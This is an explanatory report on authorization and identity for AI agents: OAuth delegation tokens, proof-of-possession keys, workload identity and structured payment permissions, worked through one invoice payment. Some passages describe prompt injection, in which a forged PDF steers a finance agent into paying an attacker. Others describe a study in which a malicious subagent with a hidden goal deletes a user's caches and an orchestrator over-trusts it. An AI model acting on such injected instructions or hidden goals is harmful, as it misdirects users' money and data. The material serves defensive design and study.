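In the tokens so far, the authorization server vouches for the delegation. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed in January 2025 that the user should sign it. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that many websites use for login, and has three tokens:

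- **A user ID token** identifies Ana. Her login provider signs it, as in an ordinary web login.
- **An agent ID token** identifies her assistant and may describe its capabilities and limitations.
- **A delegation token** authorizes the assistant to act for Ana. She signs it herself, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as a hash of each.

Ana first logs in to her provider and registers the assistant there, though the assistant's vendor could automate the registration. She then issues the delegation token. Before granting access, a company checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user token and a valid agent token. The delegation token can also include the errand's purpose and limits, an expiry time, and an address where the company can report what the assistant did.

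The references make it harder to combine tokens that don't belong together. If somebody presents Ana's delegation token with another agent's ID token, the hashes won't match. Ana's signature is also better evidence in a dispute than a server's record about her. But she needs a private key and software to manage it. If that software signs whatever the assistant proposes, her signature proves little about what she wanted.

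South and colleagues consider replacing the login tokens with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a person or agent can hold and present without contacting a central provider. The holder can show each company only the details it needs. They find combining the two more practical for now, because existing login software already handles tasks such as renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one recipient. A system built only on credentials would have to reproduce all of that.

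### When the companies have separate servers

The worked example assumed one authorization server for everybody. In practice, the payment company has its own, and the finance company may too. Later OAuth extensions make different assumptions about what those companies have in common.

**Transaction tokens** are meant for use within one trust domain, typically a single company. After the payment company accepts the finance agent's call, its systems may pass the job from a fraud check to a ledger and then to a bank connection. The company can exchange the outside token for a short-lived transaction token when the call arrives, and each internal service then sends that token to the next. The ledger can use the token to verify that the payment is for Ana, without relying on the fraud check for that information.

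A version of transaction tokens for agents adds fields for the agent and the principal behind it. According to Prakash, it has no rules for narrowing the permission at each step, so a downstream service gets the same authority as its caller. That is tolerable inside one company, where the same team can control every service. It would be a poor fit for the handover between Ana's assistant and an outside finance company, which transaction tokens aren't designed for.

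**The identity assertion grant** connects two organisations through a login system that both trust. MCP's optional Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension relies on it. Suppose that Ana works in a company's accounts department and uses the assistant there:

1. She logs in to the assistant through her employer's login system.
2. The assistant asks that system for a signed assertion about Ana, addressed to the payment company's authorization server. This request is a token exchange, and the employer's policy determines whether it succeeds.
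3. The assistant gives the assertion to the payment company's authorization server, which issues an ordinary access token.

Ana doesn't see a consent page for each tool, and her employer can cut off access in one place. But the payment company must already have agreed to accept her employer's assertions, and the assistant must be software the employer knows. This suits a firm with a hundred approved tools. If Ana is a private customer, no employer mediates between the companies. Even at work, the finance agent would need its own arrangement before it could use the same route.

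### Two proposals called AAuth

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) deals with agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where the user has no browser to approve access in. The agent collects personal information from the user during the conversation and uses it to obtain an access token. This addresses the first handover, from a person to an agent, but adds nothing to the record of later ones.

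*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) starts from a different premise, and the shared name is a coincidence. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, now thinks that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. In his design, Ana has a person server, which represents her, handles her consent and logs what her agents do. To call the payment tool for her, the finance agent asks her person server for a token. It signs this request with its own key and encloses the token it got from the assistant, as evidence of whom it is acting for. The payment tool then issues a signed statement of the access it requires. The finance agent takes this statement back to the person server, which approves or refuses the access based on what Ana asked for.

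Earlier versions of Hardt's protocol recorded the chain in an `act` field, but he removed it because, in his words, "It served no reader." The payment tool can already identify the caller from the signature on the request. It has no relationship with the parties further back, so it can't evaluate them, and naming them would reveal to the payment company which software Ana uses. Her person server can identify every party in the chain because it authorizes every hop.

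This is the best argument against sending the full chain to every receiver. It also fits the RFC, under which the payment tool couldn't use earlier actors in an access decision. But receivers also keep records for disputes. If Ana denies ordering the payment, the payment company would need evidence from a log kept on her behalf. Including the chain in the token would give the company its own copy.

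Hardt also rejects the rule that a permission can only shrink as it passes from one party to the next. A flight-booking service has to charge a card through a payment processor, which neither the traveller nor her agent could do directly, so the permission for that charge is not a subset of the permission she gave the agent. The same is true when the payment company instructs a bank to settle Ana's invoice. In Hardt's protocol, the person server judges each hop separately.

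Macaroons and AIP would handle the bank differently. Ana's token would limit what the finance agent may ask of the payment company, which would then use its own authority at the bank. Ana's token would keep its mathematical guarantee, but the last hop would not include her. Hardt's version includes her in every hop but replaces the guarantee with a judgement, which he allows a person, a set of automated rules or an AI agent to make.

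### Which of these are standards?

Of these proposals, only token exchange is a finished standard. The OAuth working group, which maintains OAuth at the Internet Engineering Task Force, has adopted some of the others, so it has agreed to develop them but may still change them. The rest, like AIP, are individual drafts, which expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

| Proposal | What it would record or permit | Status |
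|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | User, current actor and optional earlier actors | Standard since 2020 |
| Transaction tokens | The user behind a request inside one trust domain | Working-group draft, unfinished in April 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents | The agent and its principal as well | Began as an individual draft |
| Identity assertion grant | A user's identity, from an employer to another company | Working-group draft |
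| Prasad and colleagues | A consistent path across exchanges | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| McGuinness | The actor, in the same form in each token type | Individual draft, April 2026 |
| Rosenberg and White | Access for agents reached by phone or text | Individual draft, expired April 2026 |
| Hardt | Approval of each hop by a person server | Individual draft, version 11, September 2026 |

According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the working group in June that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared within six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. He had used Claude to find and evaluate them because there were too many for one person to read. He argued that agents need "a more capable delegation mechanism than sub and act.sub". Other speakers objected that people were proposing solutions before they had agreed on the problem.

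Hardt told the same meeting that his protocol had three deployments, with four more on the way. That is still few, though many drafts have none. The group's chair gave existing working-group documents priority over all the new drafts, and asked to see people willing to implement and deploy a proposal before the group spent time on it.

Two other individual drafts build on existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply current OAuth and machine-identity standards to agents, without defining a new protocol. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover cross-company identity, evidence of consent and delegation over several hops. At the June meeting, Pieter Kasselman distinguished such short-term repairs from replacing infrastructure,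 which he expected to take nearly a decade.

### Asking a server or narrowing the token offline

Token exchange and Hardt's person server both require a server for every handover, while macaroons and Biscuit let the holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting a server. South recommends token exchange for centrally managed systems and offline narrowing for decentralized ones. Ana's payment is partly centrally managed and partly decentralized, so the choice depends on four things.

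**Control.** A server can apply the policy in force at the time of the handover. If the payment company stopped trusting the finance agent this morning, its server can refuse an exchange this afternoon, whereas a token that the assistant narrowed yesterday still verifies. The server can also detect that the assistant has requested two 500-euro tokens for one invoice, and it can pause to ask Ana. South describes an OpenID standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that lets the server send a request to her phone, optionally with a message describing the payment, while the agent continues with other work.

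The server has to see every handover to do all this. Its operator learns which agents Ana uses and which companies she deals with, and an attacker who takes it over can issue tokens in anyone's name. Hardt lists his own person server as a high-value target for this reason.

If the authorization server is down, agents can't obtain tokens for new handovers. They can keep using the tokens they have, but short-lived ones will soon expire. Agents can still pass on a Biscuit during an outage.

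Processing AIP tokens took only a few milliseconds in Prakash's live test, which did not time a token exchange for comparison. An exchange needs a trip across the network. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, which is a reasonable guess, three would add 150 milliseconds, or about 5%, to the 2.7-second job in that test.

The delay is a weak reason to avoid a server when a language model runs at every hop. An agent can reuse a token at the same service until the token expires, so the delay grows with the number of services and handovers, not the number of calls. This applies even to South's example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds. Hardt's protocol is slower, because each new downstream service requires two requests to the person server.

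In a token exchange, the authorization server must already recognise everyone involved. Before Ana's payment can go through, the payment company's server must be able to validate both the token that names Ana and the one that names the finance agent. A hundred companies with their own servers could need thousands of these trust arrangements, unless they all joined a federation with common rules.

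Offline tokens reduce this work but don't remove it. If the payment company issued the original token to Ana's assistant, it can verify any narrowed copy without knowing the finance agent. This helps when the assistant picks a finance agent the company has never heard of. But the company still needs a prior relationship with Ana, and if it wants to know who the finance agent is, as banks often must, it needs a reason to trust the name in the token.

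Companies can also combine the methods. An individual draft by Li and colleagues would let an OAuth client create a subordinate token with part of its own permission, so only the first grant would have to come from a server. In Ana's case, the finance agent could obtain one token by exchange, which would let the payment company check the agent and apply its current policy. The agent could then create a token with less permission for the helper that handles invoice 2071, without contacting the server again. The payment company would no longer see the helper, but it would still know which company to hold responsible.

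## Does the receiver need to know which agent is asking?

If a helper pays invoice 2071 with a narrowed token, the payment company may never learn that the helper exists. On the capability view, the company doesn't need the helper's name to decide, because its code has verified the token, which permits one payment of up to 480 euros to Harbour Print from Ana's account. Asking for a name could even do harm, because a company that pays whenever it recognises the finance agent is again using the access control list that let Ben charge his bill to Ana.

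On the identity view, a valid token is too little. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that agents should be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. People who hold this view usually have four purposes in mind, which call for different information:

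| Purpose | What the payment company needs |
|---|---|
| Stop a thief from using a copied token | Proof that the caller holds the right key |
| Withdraw permission | An identifier for one token or, to stop a compromised agent everywhere, one that all its tokens share |
| Audit | An identifier that somebody can later trace to a particular piece of software |
| Liability | A person or company that it can bill or sue |

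An agent's own name is of limited use for establishing liability. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, points out that an agent has no legal personhood and gets its standing from a human or an organisation. The finance agent's name helps Ana's lawyer only if the lawyer can trace it to the finance company.

### A key instead of a name

A sender-constrained token can satisfy both views. One widely used method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), would work like this for Ana's payment:

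1. The finance agent's software generates a pair of keys. When it requests a token, it sends the public key with a short proof signed with the private key.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token.
3. For every call, the software signs a new proof containing the web address it is calling, the time, a number it uses only once and a hash of the token.
4. The payment tool's code verifies the proof and checks that the key behind it matches the hash in the token.

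Requiring the proof stops a thief who finds the token in a log, but not one who controls the finance agent's computer, because the software there will sign for them. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so the receiver couldn't use it to detect that a relay had decrypted the message and changed the amount.

The token can name the parties as well:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "https://finance-agent.example" },
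  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the finance agent's public key" }
}
```

AGNTCY's example token for a single A2A task combines the same fields, although its software doesn't issue such tokens yet. If the server left out `sub` and `act`, the token would be just as well protected against theft, but the company would know only that today's caller holds the same key as yesterday's. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to require a key, but the case for requiring a name has to rest on the other three purposes.

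### Agents that hide behind their users

Many agents today have no key or identity of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Most of the rest let agents use credentials made for people.

NIST's August post describes several ways people give agents access. Some hand agents their passwords or run them on a laptop under their own account, so the agent in effect impersonates the user. Developers give agents API keys that never expire and leave those keys in settings files. Companies give agents overly broad access, which is riskier with an agent because it may try many routes to a goal and use whatever tools or data it finds.

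Asking a person to approve each step doesn't solve the problem. A user who sees too many requests from an agent will learn to click "allow", and the approval is then weak evidence of what the user wanted. NIST compares this with attacks in which someone sends so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. An agent's request for more information can also become a way to obtain a password.

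NIST thinks companies can already fix much of this with existing standards, including OAuth and DPoP. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), a concept paper, proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*) and led to a series of posts. The August post promised a follow-up on design principles, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

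A private customer's agent is harder to identify than an employee's. The payment company doesn't control Ana's assistant, and if she has given it her password, the company may be unable to tell it from Ana. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would tie an agent to its user. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* adds that websites' bot detection mostly exists to block automation, not to recognize an agent that a customer has authorized. An agent that identifies itself may therefore be more likely to be blocked than one that passes for Ana.

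### What "the agent" could mean

A rule that every request must identify the agent is ambiguous, because at least five things could count as the agent in Ana's payment:

| Meaning | In Ana's payment | Weakness as an identity |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The language model that the finance company rents | Many unrelated agents use the same one |
| The software | The finance agent, with its instructions, tools and settings | The company can change any of these overnight |
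| A running instance | The process that handled invoice 2071 | It may be gone a minute later |
| The operator | The finance company | It doesn't show which of the company's agents made the mistake |
| The principal | Ana | She didn't choose the account number |

Otsuka and colleagues warn that confusing these levels leads people to the wrong solution. For example, a hash of the model's weights can't distinguish the finance agent from a competitor's agent built on the same model. They argue that most identity-related weaknesses are in the software, where someone can inject instructions, steal credentials or abuse a tool without changing the model.

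For Ana's payment, the operator matters most before the money moves, because the payment company has to decide whom to deal with. The running instance matters afterwards, when an engineer is tracing which process read the fraudulent PDF. If a protocol had only a single `agent_id` field, each company would have to guess whether the other had used it for the operator or the instance.

### What the identity schemes establish

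Within one company, the usual way to identify agents is workload identity, which gives each running program or service (a "workload") its own credential. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for it. Identity software checks properties of a process, such as the machine it runs on and the account it runs under, then issues a short-lived certificate or signed token that names the workload. Developers therefore don't have to put a permanent secret in a settings file.

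Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE and related work the most mature option for authentication. They also note that it authenticates "the container and not the content", meaning it shows that a trusted process is calling but not what the process will do next. They say workload identity can distinguish thousands of copies of an agent, but a company can also give all the copies the same SPIFFE name, and then the credential won't show which copy paid an invoice.

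AIMS, an individual IETF draft, is more ambitious. According to an April 2026 review by Otsuka and colleagues, it combines existing standards, provides for "dual-identity credentials", and covers the management of an agent from creation to retirement. Its security sections were still unfinished at the time of the review.

Both the finance company and the payment company could use SPIFFE internally and still have no reason to trust each other's names. Campbell (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, addresses this gap with co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and Defakto Security. Suppose that the finance agent runs on a hosting platform:

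1. The payment company configures its authorization server once to trust the platform's identity provider.
2. The provider signs a statement that names one workload, the finance agent.
3. The agent presents the statement to the payment company's server and receives an access token.

The server doesn't reject a workload for being new, so nobody has to register each agent by hand. This saves real work, since Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems. The server still decides what the workload may do, and it can consider the platform's information about the workload. The identifier is opaque, meaning that it reveals nothing by itself. The platform never reassigns it to another workload, so an old log entry can't come to refer to a different agent.

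The grant covers only a workload acting for itself. It would identify the finance agent to the payment company but would not show that Ana ordered anything. However, Campbell intends it to work alongside delegation tokens in which the workload is the actor. The draft dates from November 2026 and describes itself as exploratory. Its authors' employers have not committed to it.

Signed agent cards identify an agent by its published description. AGNTCY adds a badge, a verifiable credential that contains the agent's card. The agent's identifier can come from the login system its company already uses, or the company can issue one itself. A separate file lists the agent's public keys. The payment company can use the badge and these keys to check who published the agent's description, even if it has never dealt with the finance company before.

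As with a signed card, the receiver must decide separately whether to trust a badge's issuer. Anyone can copy a badge, because the issuer publishes it, so the caller must also prove that it holds one of the agent's keys. If the finance company uses one key for the badge and an unrelated key for its OAuth tokens, the payment company needs another way to connect the two.

### What a valid credential leaves open

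None of these schemes shows that the agent is uncompromised or that its instructions are sound. When the finance agent reads the fraudulent invoice, its process, key, card and badge all stay the same, and it sends the money to the attacker under its real name. More generally, Otsuka and colleagues argue that because a model can respond differently to the same input, a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

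*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes closing part of this gap by checking behaviour. Its scheme ties an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a record of how it normally performs, a cryptographic identifier and a delegation from a responsible person. If someone secretly replaced the model, the agent's behaviour should stop matching the record, even if the original issuer had vouched for the replacement. The paper proves that the scheme detects tampering under stated assumptions.

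This could expose a substituted model, but it is a poor defence against the altered invoice, because the model is the same one as yesterday and finance agents normally make payments like 480 euros to a supplier. Ramil and colleagues also assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. A new identifier with a valid signature is therefore weak evidence of anything, and an agent with a bad reputation can get another identifier.

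Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agents need an identity system designed from first principles, whereas NIST wants to build on existing standards. They disagree partly about what identity should accomplish. Existing standards can give the finance agent a name, a key and a responsible operator, which covers the purposes in the first table, but they can't certify its conduct. Nothing in the reviewed proposals suggests that a new kind of identifier could.

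### When a model reads the name

A name can also cause harm if it reaches the language model. An agent choosing helpers may see which model each one runs on and trust a familiar name too much.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an orchestrator, an agent that hands work to subagents and decides whose answer to act on. Three of its four subagents served the user. The fourth had a private goal that put the user at risk, such as following an attacker's instructions. The tasks came from 30 dangerous situations, including malicious add-ons and web pages with injected instructions.

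Mao and colleagues varied what the orchestrator saw about its subagents. Some tasks hid the subagents' identities, some showed each subagent's model, its tier (top-level or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family, and others falsified one of these labels. They also varied the harmful goal and how many subagents the orchestrator had to consult, which made 1,890 tasks in all. They tested 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three agent programs, which produced 27,826 valid runs.

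In one run, the user asked for more disk space, and a malicious cleaning tool installed on the system deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator had assigned a subagent that falsely appeared to belong to its own model family to run the tool. The subagent that actually belonged to that family only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the work after the deletion.

Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response. When another subagent contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average (48% to 100% across the 16 combinations). When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

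The 72% seems to describe an uncommon situation, because Mao and colleagues recorded authority that persisted after a contradiction in only 760 runs. The figures for single combinations may also rest on few cases. Following the risky subagent didn't always end badly. Kimi-K2.6 in the OpenCode program did so every time it was contradicted, yet had one of the lowest scores for final harm. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed well but not perfectly with experts on 96 runs. The paper's paired examples change the subagents' models as well as the labels, so they illustrate the effect but don't isolate it.

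Of three defences, hiding the identities helped most consistently. Making the orchestrator verify before acting helped only when the surrounding program returned enough evidence.

A signed card would prevent some false labels, since a cheap subagent couldn't easily pose as another company's best one, but an orchestrator could still trust a genuine label too much. Ana's assistant could instead have ordinary code verify and log the finance agent's identity, and keep the brand out of the model's prompt. The model would lose a legitimate clue about which helper is more capable, but code could choose helpers by their past results.

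### What names reveal

Hardt dropped the delegation chain from his protocol partly because it reveals which software Ana uses. A full chain can also expose the companies involved. If the finance company's helper appeared as `invoice-reader.docscan-partner.example`, the payment company would learn that an outside firm reads the finance company's invoices. Over thousands of payments, a log of these chains would reveal the finance company's suppliers and internal organisation as well as its customers.

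Replacing Ana's name with a pseudonym may not hide her. If her assistant works only for her and has its own permanent identifier or key, that identifier singles her out as well as her name would. A bookshop, a clinic and a payment company that all received it could match their records. An identifier's permanence makes it useful both in old logs and for tracking.

**Per-service identifiers** prevent this kind of matching. The assistant's provider could keep a secret and compute a different identifier for each company:

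```text
for the payment company:  HMAC(secret, "pay.example | ana-assistant")
for the bookshop:         HMAC(secret, "books.example | ana-assistant")
```

The payment company receives the same value every time, so it can recognise, limit or block the assistant. It can't work out the value that the bookshop receives. OpenID Connect already offers a similar option for users. The assistant would also need a separate key for each company, because a shared key would link the records again.

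This privacy makes auditing harder. An investigator who compares the two companies' logs can't tell that both dealt with the same assistant unless the provider helps. The provider therefore has to retain its secret and its records, answer legitimate requests and stay in business. Companies also can't warn each other about a compromised assistant by circulating its identifier. The provider itself may still be able to track Ana across companies.

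**Selective disclosure** lets an agent show part of a signed credential. Suppose that an issuer vouches for the finance company's name, its licence number and the outside firm that reads its invoices. The issuer adds a different random value, a salt, to each item, hashes the results and signs the list of hashes:

```text
Signed:  hash(salt1, "operator: Finance Company")
         hash(salt2, "licence: 4471")
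         hash(salt3, "subcontractor: DocScan")

Shown:   salt1, "operator: Finance Company"
         salt2, "licence: 4471"
```

The payment company hashes the two items it receives and finds both results in the signed list. It can't guess the subcontractor from the third hash, because it doesn't have the salt. If it keeps the signed list, the finance company can reveal the third item later, and an auditor can check that the item hasn't been changed. But the finance company might refuse, or might have deleted the salt. Selective disclosure doesn't prevent tracking by itself. Two companies that receive the same signed list can recognise it, so the issuer would have to supply a fresh credential for each.

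An errand number could recover some of the lost traceability. Ana's assistant would pick a random number for invoice 2071, and every company on the route would log it next to its own per-service identifiers. If there were a fraud, an investigator could match the companies' logs for that invoice but could not connect it to anything else Ana had done.

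## Can a permission express what the user meant?

Ana asked for one payment to Harbour Print, of at most 500 euros, by Friday. The usual OAuth scope is `payments:write`, which would also allow a payment of 5,000 euros to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues list what a scope such as `files.read` leaves out: the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, the number of calls, and an expiry tied to the end of the task. They consider the token format solved and see the open problem as how to turn a sentence in ordinary language into something that code can enforce.

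### A structured permission for Ana's invoice

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client describe the access it wants in a structured field, `authorization_details`, instead of naming a scope. AGNTCY uses the field in a sample token that permits an agent to restart one named service. Ana's grant might look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "invoice_payment",
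    "actions": ["pay"],
    "locations": ["https://pay.example"],
    "payee": "Harbour Print",
    "invoice": "2071",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "500.00" },
    "pay_before": "2026-12-12T00:00:00+01:00",
    "max_payments": 1
  }
]
```

The payment company uses `type` to determine which other fields to expect. The fields from `payee` down are invented for this example, so the company would have to define them and the finance agent's developers would have to learn the definitions.

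A payment tool that checks these fields will refuse 5,000 euros, a second payment, or a payment on Saturday. But Ana took several things for granted that the permission leaves open:

| What Ana assumed | What the permission contains |
|---|---|
| The invoice is genuine | A number, which a forged copy would also have |
| The money goes to Harbour Print's account | A name |
| The agent pays what she owes | Any amount up to 500 euros |
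| Nobody has paid the invoice already | A limit on payments made with this token only |
| The money arrives by Friday | A deadline for sending it |

Adding an `account` field would help only if Ana's software copied the number from an older, genuine invoice. If the software copied it from the forged PDF, the field would guarantee that the money reached the attacker. No field can make the invoice genuine, because a value such as `"genuine": true` is only as reliable as the check used to set it.

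### Deriving a permission from a task

Software has to derive the permission from Ana's words, because she won't write it in JSON. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) assigns this job to the authorization server, which normally receives only the scopes that an agent requests. In the paper's design, a trusted proxy also sends the server the user's original prompt, and a language model at the server judges whether each requested tool suits the task.

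To test this, they picked sets of one to three tools from 12 public MCP servers and had GPT-4o write tasks that needed them. They then mixed correct tool requests with wrong ones, most of which came from the same MCP server as the correct tool. GPT-4o also did the judging:

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools that it granted | Granted tools that the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
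| One | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 81% |

The errors add up over a task, because an agent that receives two of its three tools usually can't finish. When El Helou and colleagues combined the decisions for each three-tool task, they found that GPT-4o had refused something necessary 78% of the time. On a public dataset whose tasks spell out each action, it granted 86% of the needed tools even when a task needed three, so the wording of the task matters a great deal. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably do better.

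Better matching would still leave Ana with a broad permission. This method chooses among tools, so even a perfect match for her task would allow `make_payment` for any amount and any payee.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *MiniScope* against relying on a language model to confine an agent, because a model can't give rigorous guarantees. MiniScope starts from the calls in the agent's plan and looks for permissions that cover them, taking into account that some OAuth scopes contain others. If several sets of permissions would work, it picks the best one under a cost model, using an integer program (a standard method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices).

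The cost model matters because a task may have no single narrowest permission. Suppose an agent could find Harbour Print's last invoice by reading either all of Ana's mail or all of her files. Either permission is sufficient, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether MiniScope's lowest-cost choice is unique. Applying "least privilege" can therefore require somebody to judge whether Ana's mail is more private than her files, possibly without her ever knowing.

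### Checking the whole operation

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, try to authorize the exact call, including its arguments. In their system, PAuth, each server works out from the user's task which call it should expect. Their main example is a user who wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and her software sends it to both banks.
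2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code extracts the one transfer that Chase should expect: to the Citi account, for a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance is above 1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars with its signature.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars and attaches Citi's signed figure. Chase's code repeats the calculation and allows the transfer. If the agent had asked for 301 dollars, or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user first.

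A fixed scope can't express "a quarter of my balance" because nobody knows the amount when the user consents. Sharma and colleagues also argue that narrower scopes such as `transfer_up_to_500` would multiply endlessly. That is a fair objection to named scopes but a weaker one to structured permissions, where a single `max_amount` field can hold any limit.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or a recipient, using an unnecessary tool, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without an extra question. The other 29 were vague or pointed to a file for the details. After the researchers rewrote those 29, all 100 ran without an extra question. For example, they added a sentence setting the rent to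 1,200 to the task "Please check and update my rent payment for the next month".

The perfect score therefore applies only to tasks whose text includes every value or instructions for computing it, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The approach also reduces privacy, because every connected server receives the full text of the task, including the parts meant for other companies.

Ana's request is one of the harder kind because the amount and the account number are in a PDF, and PAuth treats anything a model reads out of a file as unpredictable. The payment company would stop and ask her about the transfer. Or her assistant could read the PDF first, rewrite the task as "pay 480 euros to this account" with the new details highlighted, and have her sign that version. Either way, she would see the account number before any money moved.

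### Choosing a permission and enforcing it

A harmful payment can go through because somebody chose too broad a permission or because the software failed to enforce a good one. Experiments often measure only one of these failures. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests enforcement. The researchers wrote the permitted actions and resources for each task themselves, and the model could not change them. The service passed all eight checks on key-bound tokens, including one for a token stolen without its key. El Helou and colleagues tested only the choice of permission.

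PAuth's results depend on both a language model and ordinary code. Chase relies on a language model to derive the right transfer, so two of the researchers read the derived rules for all 100 tasks and found no mistakes. Once Chase has derived the right transfer, ordinary code accepts only calls that match it exactly, which is why no altered call got through.

People also notice a permission that is too narrow sooner than one that is too broad. A narrow permission makes a task fail, and someone complains the same day, but a broad one causes no visible problem until somebody abuses it. A company that adjusts its permissions in response to complaints will therefore tend to widen them.

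### Signed mandates for payments

Payments suit structured permissions well because an amount is a number and a payee can have an identifier. Banks also have experience with them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a 2018 European regulation that requires the code a customer enters for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and payee she sees. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

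The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, applies a similar idea to agents through mandates, which are signed statements of what the user authorizes. If she is present, she sees the finished shopping cart on a trusted screen and signs it, typically with a key held in her device's hardware. For purchases made while she is away, she signs an open mandate, which contains constraints instead of a finished cart. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, from 2026, uses a chain of signed constraints to record what the user authorized.

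Kodathala and colleagues attacked AP2's reference software. They tried to slip in a second amount that would cancel out the first, to redirect a payment by using a misleading display name, and to change a payee already fixed in an open mandate. The software rejected every attempt. The weakness they found was in the sample approval screen, which shows a name that the merchant chose, while the software checks the merchant's identifier. Two different payees could therefore look the same to the user. (A total budget also holds only if the developer's own software adds up the earlier payments.)

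If Ana's mandate named Harbour Print by an identifier that the payment network had tied to the supplier's real account, a forged PDF with another account number could not redirect the money. An ordinary bank transfer to a number on an invoice lacks this protection. A mandate can still be valid for a purchase the user never wanted. Aviv and colleagues (2026), cited by Kodathala and colleagues, argue in an analysis of AP2 that valid signatures don't guarantee that a transaction reflects the user's intent.

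### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

Suppose Ana instead writes "sort out the dispute with Harbour Print". Her assistant may have to search her mail, compare two invoices and find a delivery note. It may then pay, ask for a refund or do neither. There is no amount to put in `max_amount`, and even the list of tools depends on what the assistant finds.

Zhou and Zhang's survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), identifies a basic difficulty in expressing what a user meant as a permission. An agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates the work, and different routes to the same goal can need different permissions. In their example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records itself or send them to an outside service, which discloses them to another company. Permission to read the records doesn't settle whether the assistant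 may send them. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority for a task, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive step or enlarges the grant.

One method is to set an outer limit on permissions early, as *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does for coding agents. Before the agent has read any project files or tool output, the software around it uses a prediction of what the task will need to set a limit for the whole job. Sub-agents can receive only parts of what that limit allows. An instruction hidden in a file therefore comes too late to raise the limit. But legitimate information also comes too late. If an email says that the delivery note is in a folder outside the limit, somebody has to approve an extension.

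Developers can also train models to divide up authority more carefully. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that had to judge a reported change to a land boundary. The agent gave the satellite images to one sub-agent, the survey measurements to another and the legal definition to a third. After training, it limited each sub-agent to the tools and files for its own part, and the task still succeeded. This is a single illustrative case, and code would still need to check the trained model's choices.

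Limits on resources are often easier to state than limits on actions. South and colleagues treat the two as separate kinds of scope, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) finds resource access easier to constrain than everything an agent might do. For the dispute, Ana could let her assistant read all correspondence with Harbour Print for a week but require her approval before it sends a message or pays anything. These limits would describe her goal poorly, but ordinary code could enforce them, and the assistant could not make the worst mistakes without her approval.

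### Why a declared operation may only narrow

Under the extension that AGNTCY proposes to make up for A2A's missing skill field, Ana's assistant could attach this to its message:

```json
"https://example.org/a2a/declared-operation/v1": {
  "skillId": "pay-invoice",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "resources": ["payee:harbour-print"]
}
```

The finance agent's code could then refuse an out-of-policy request on arrival, rather than several tool calls later. It could also compare the declaration with what the agent's model later tries to do. If a sentence in the PDF caused the model to try to change the supplier's stored bank details, the comparison would show that the assistant had asked only for a payment.

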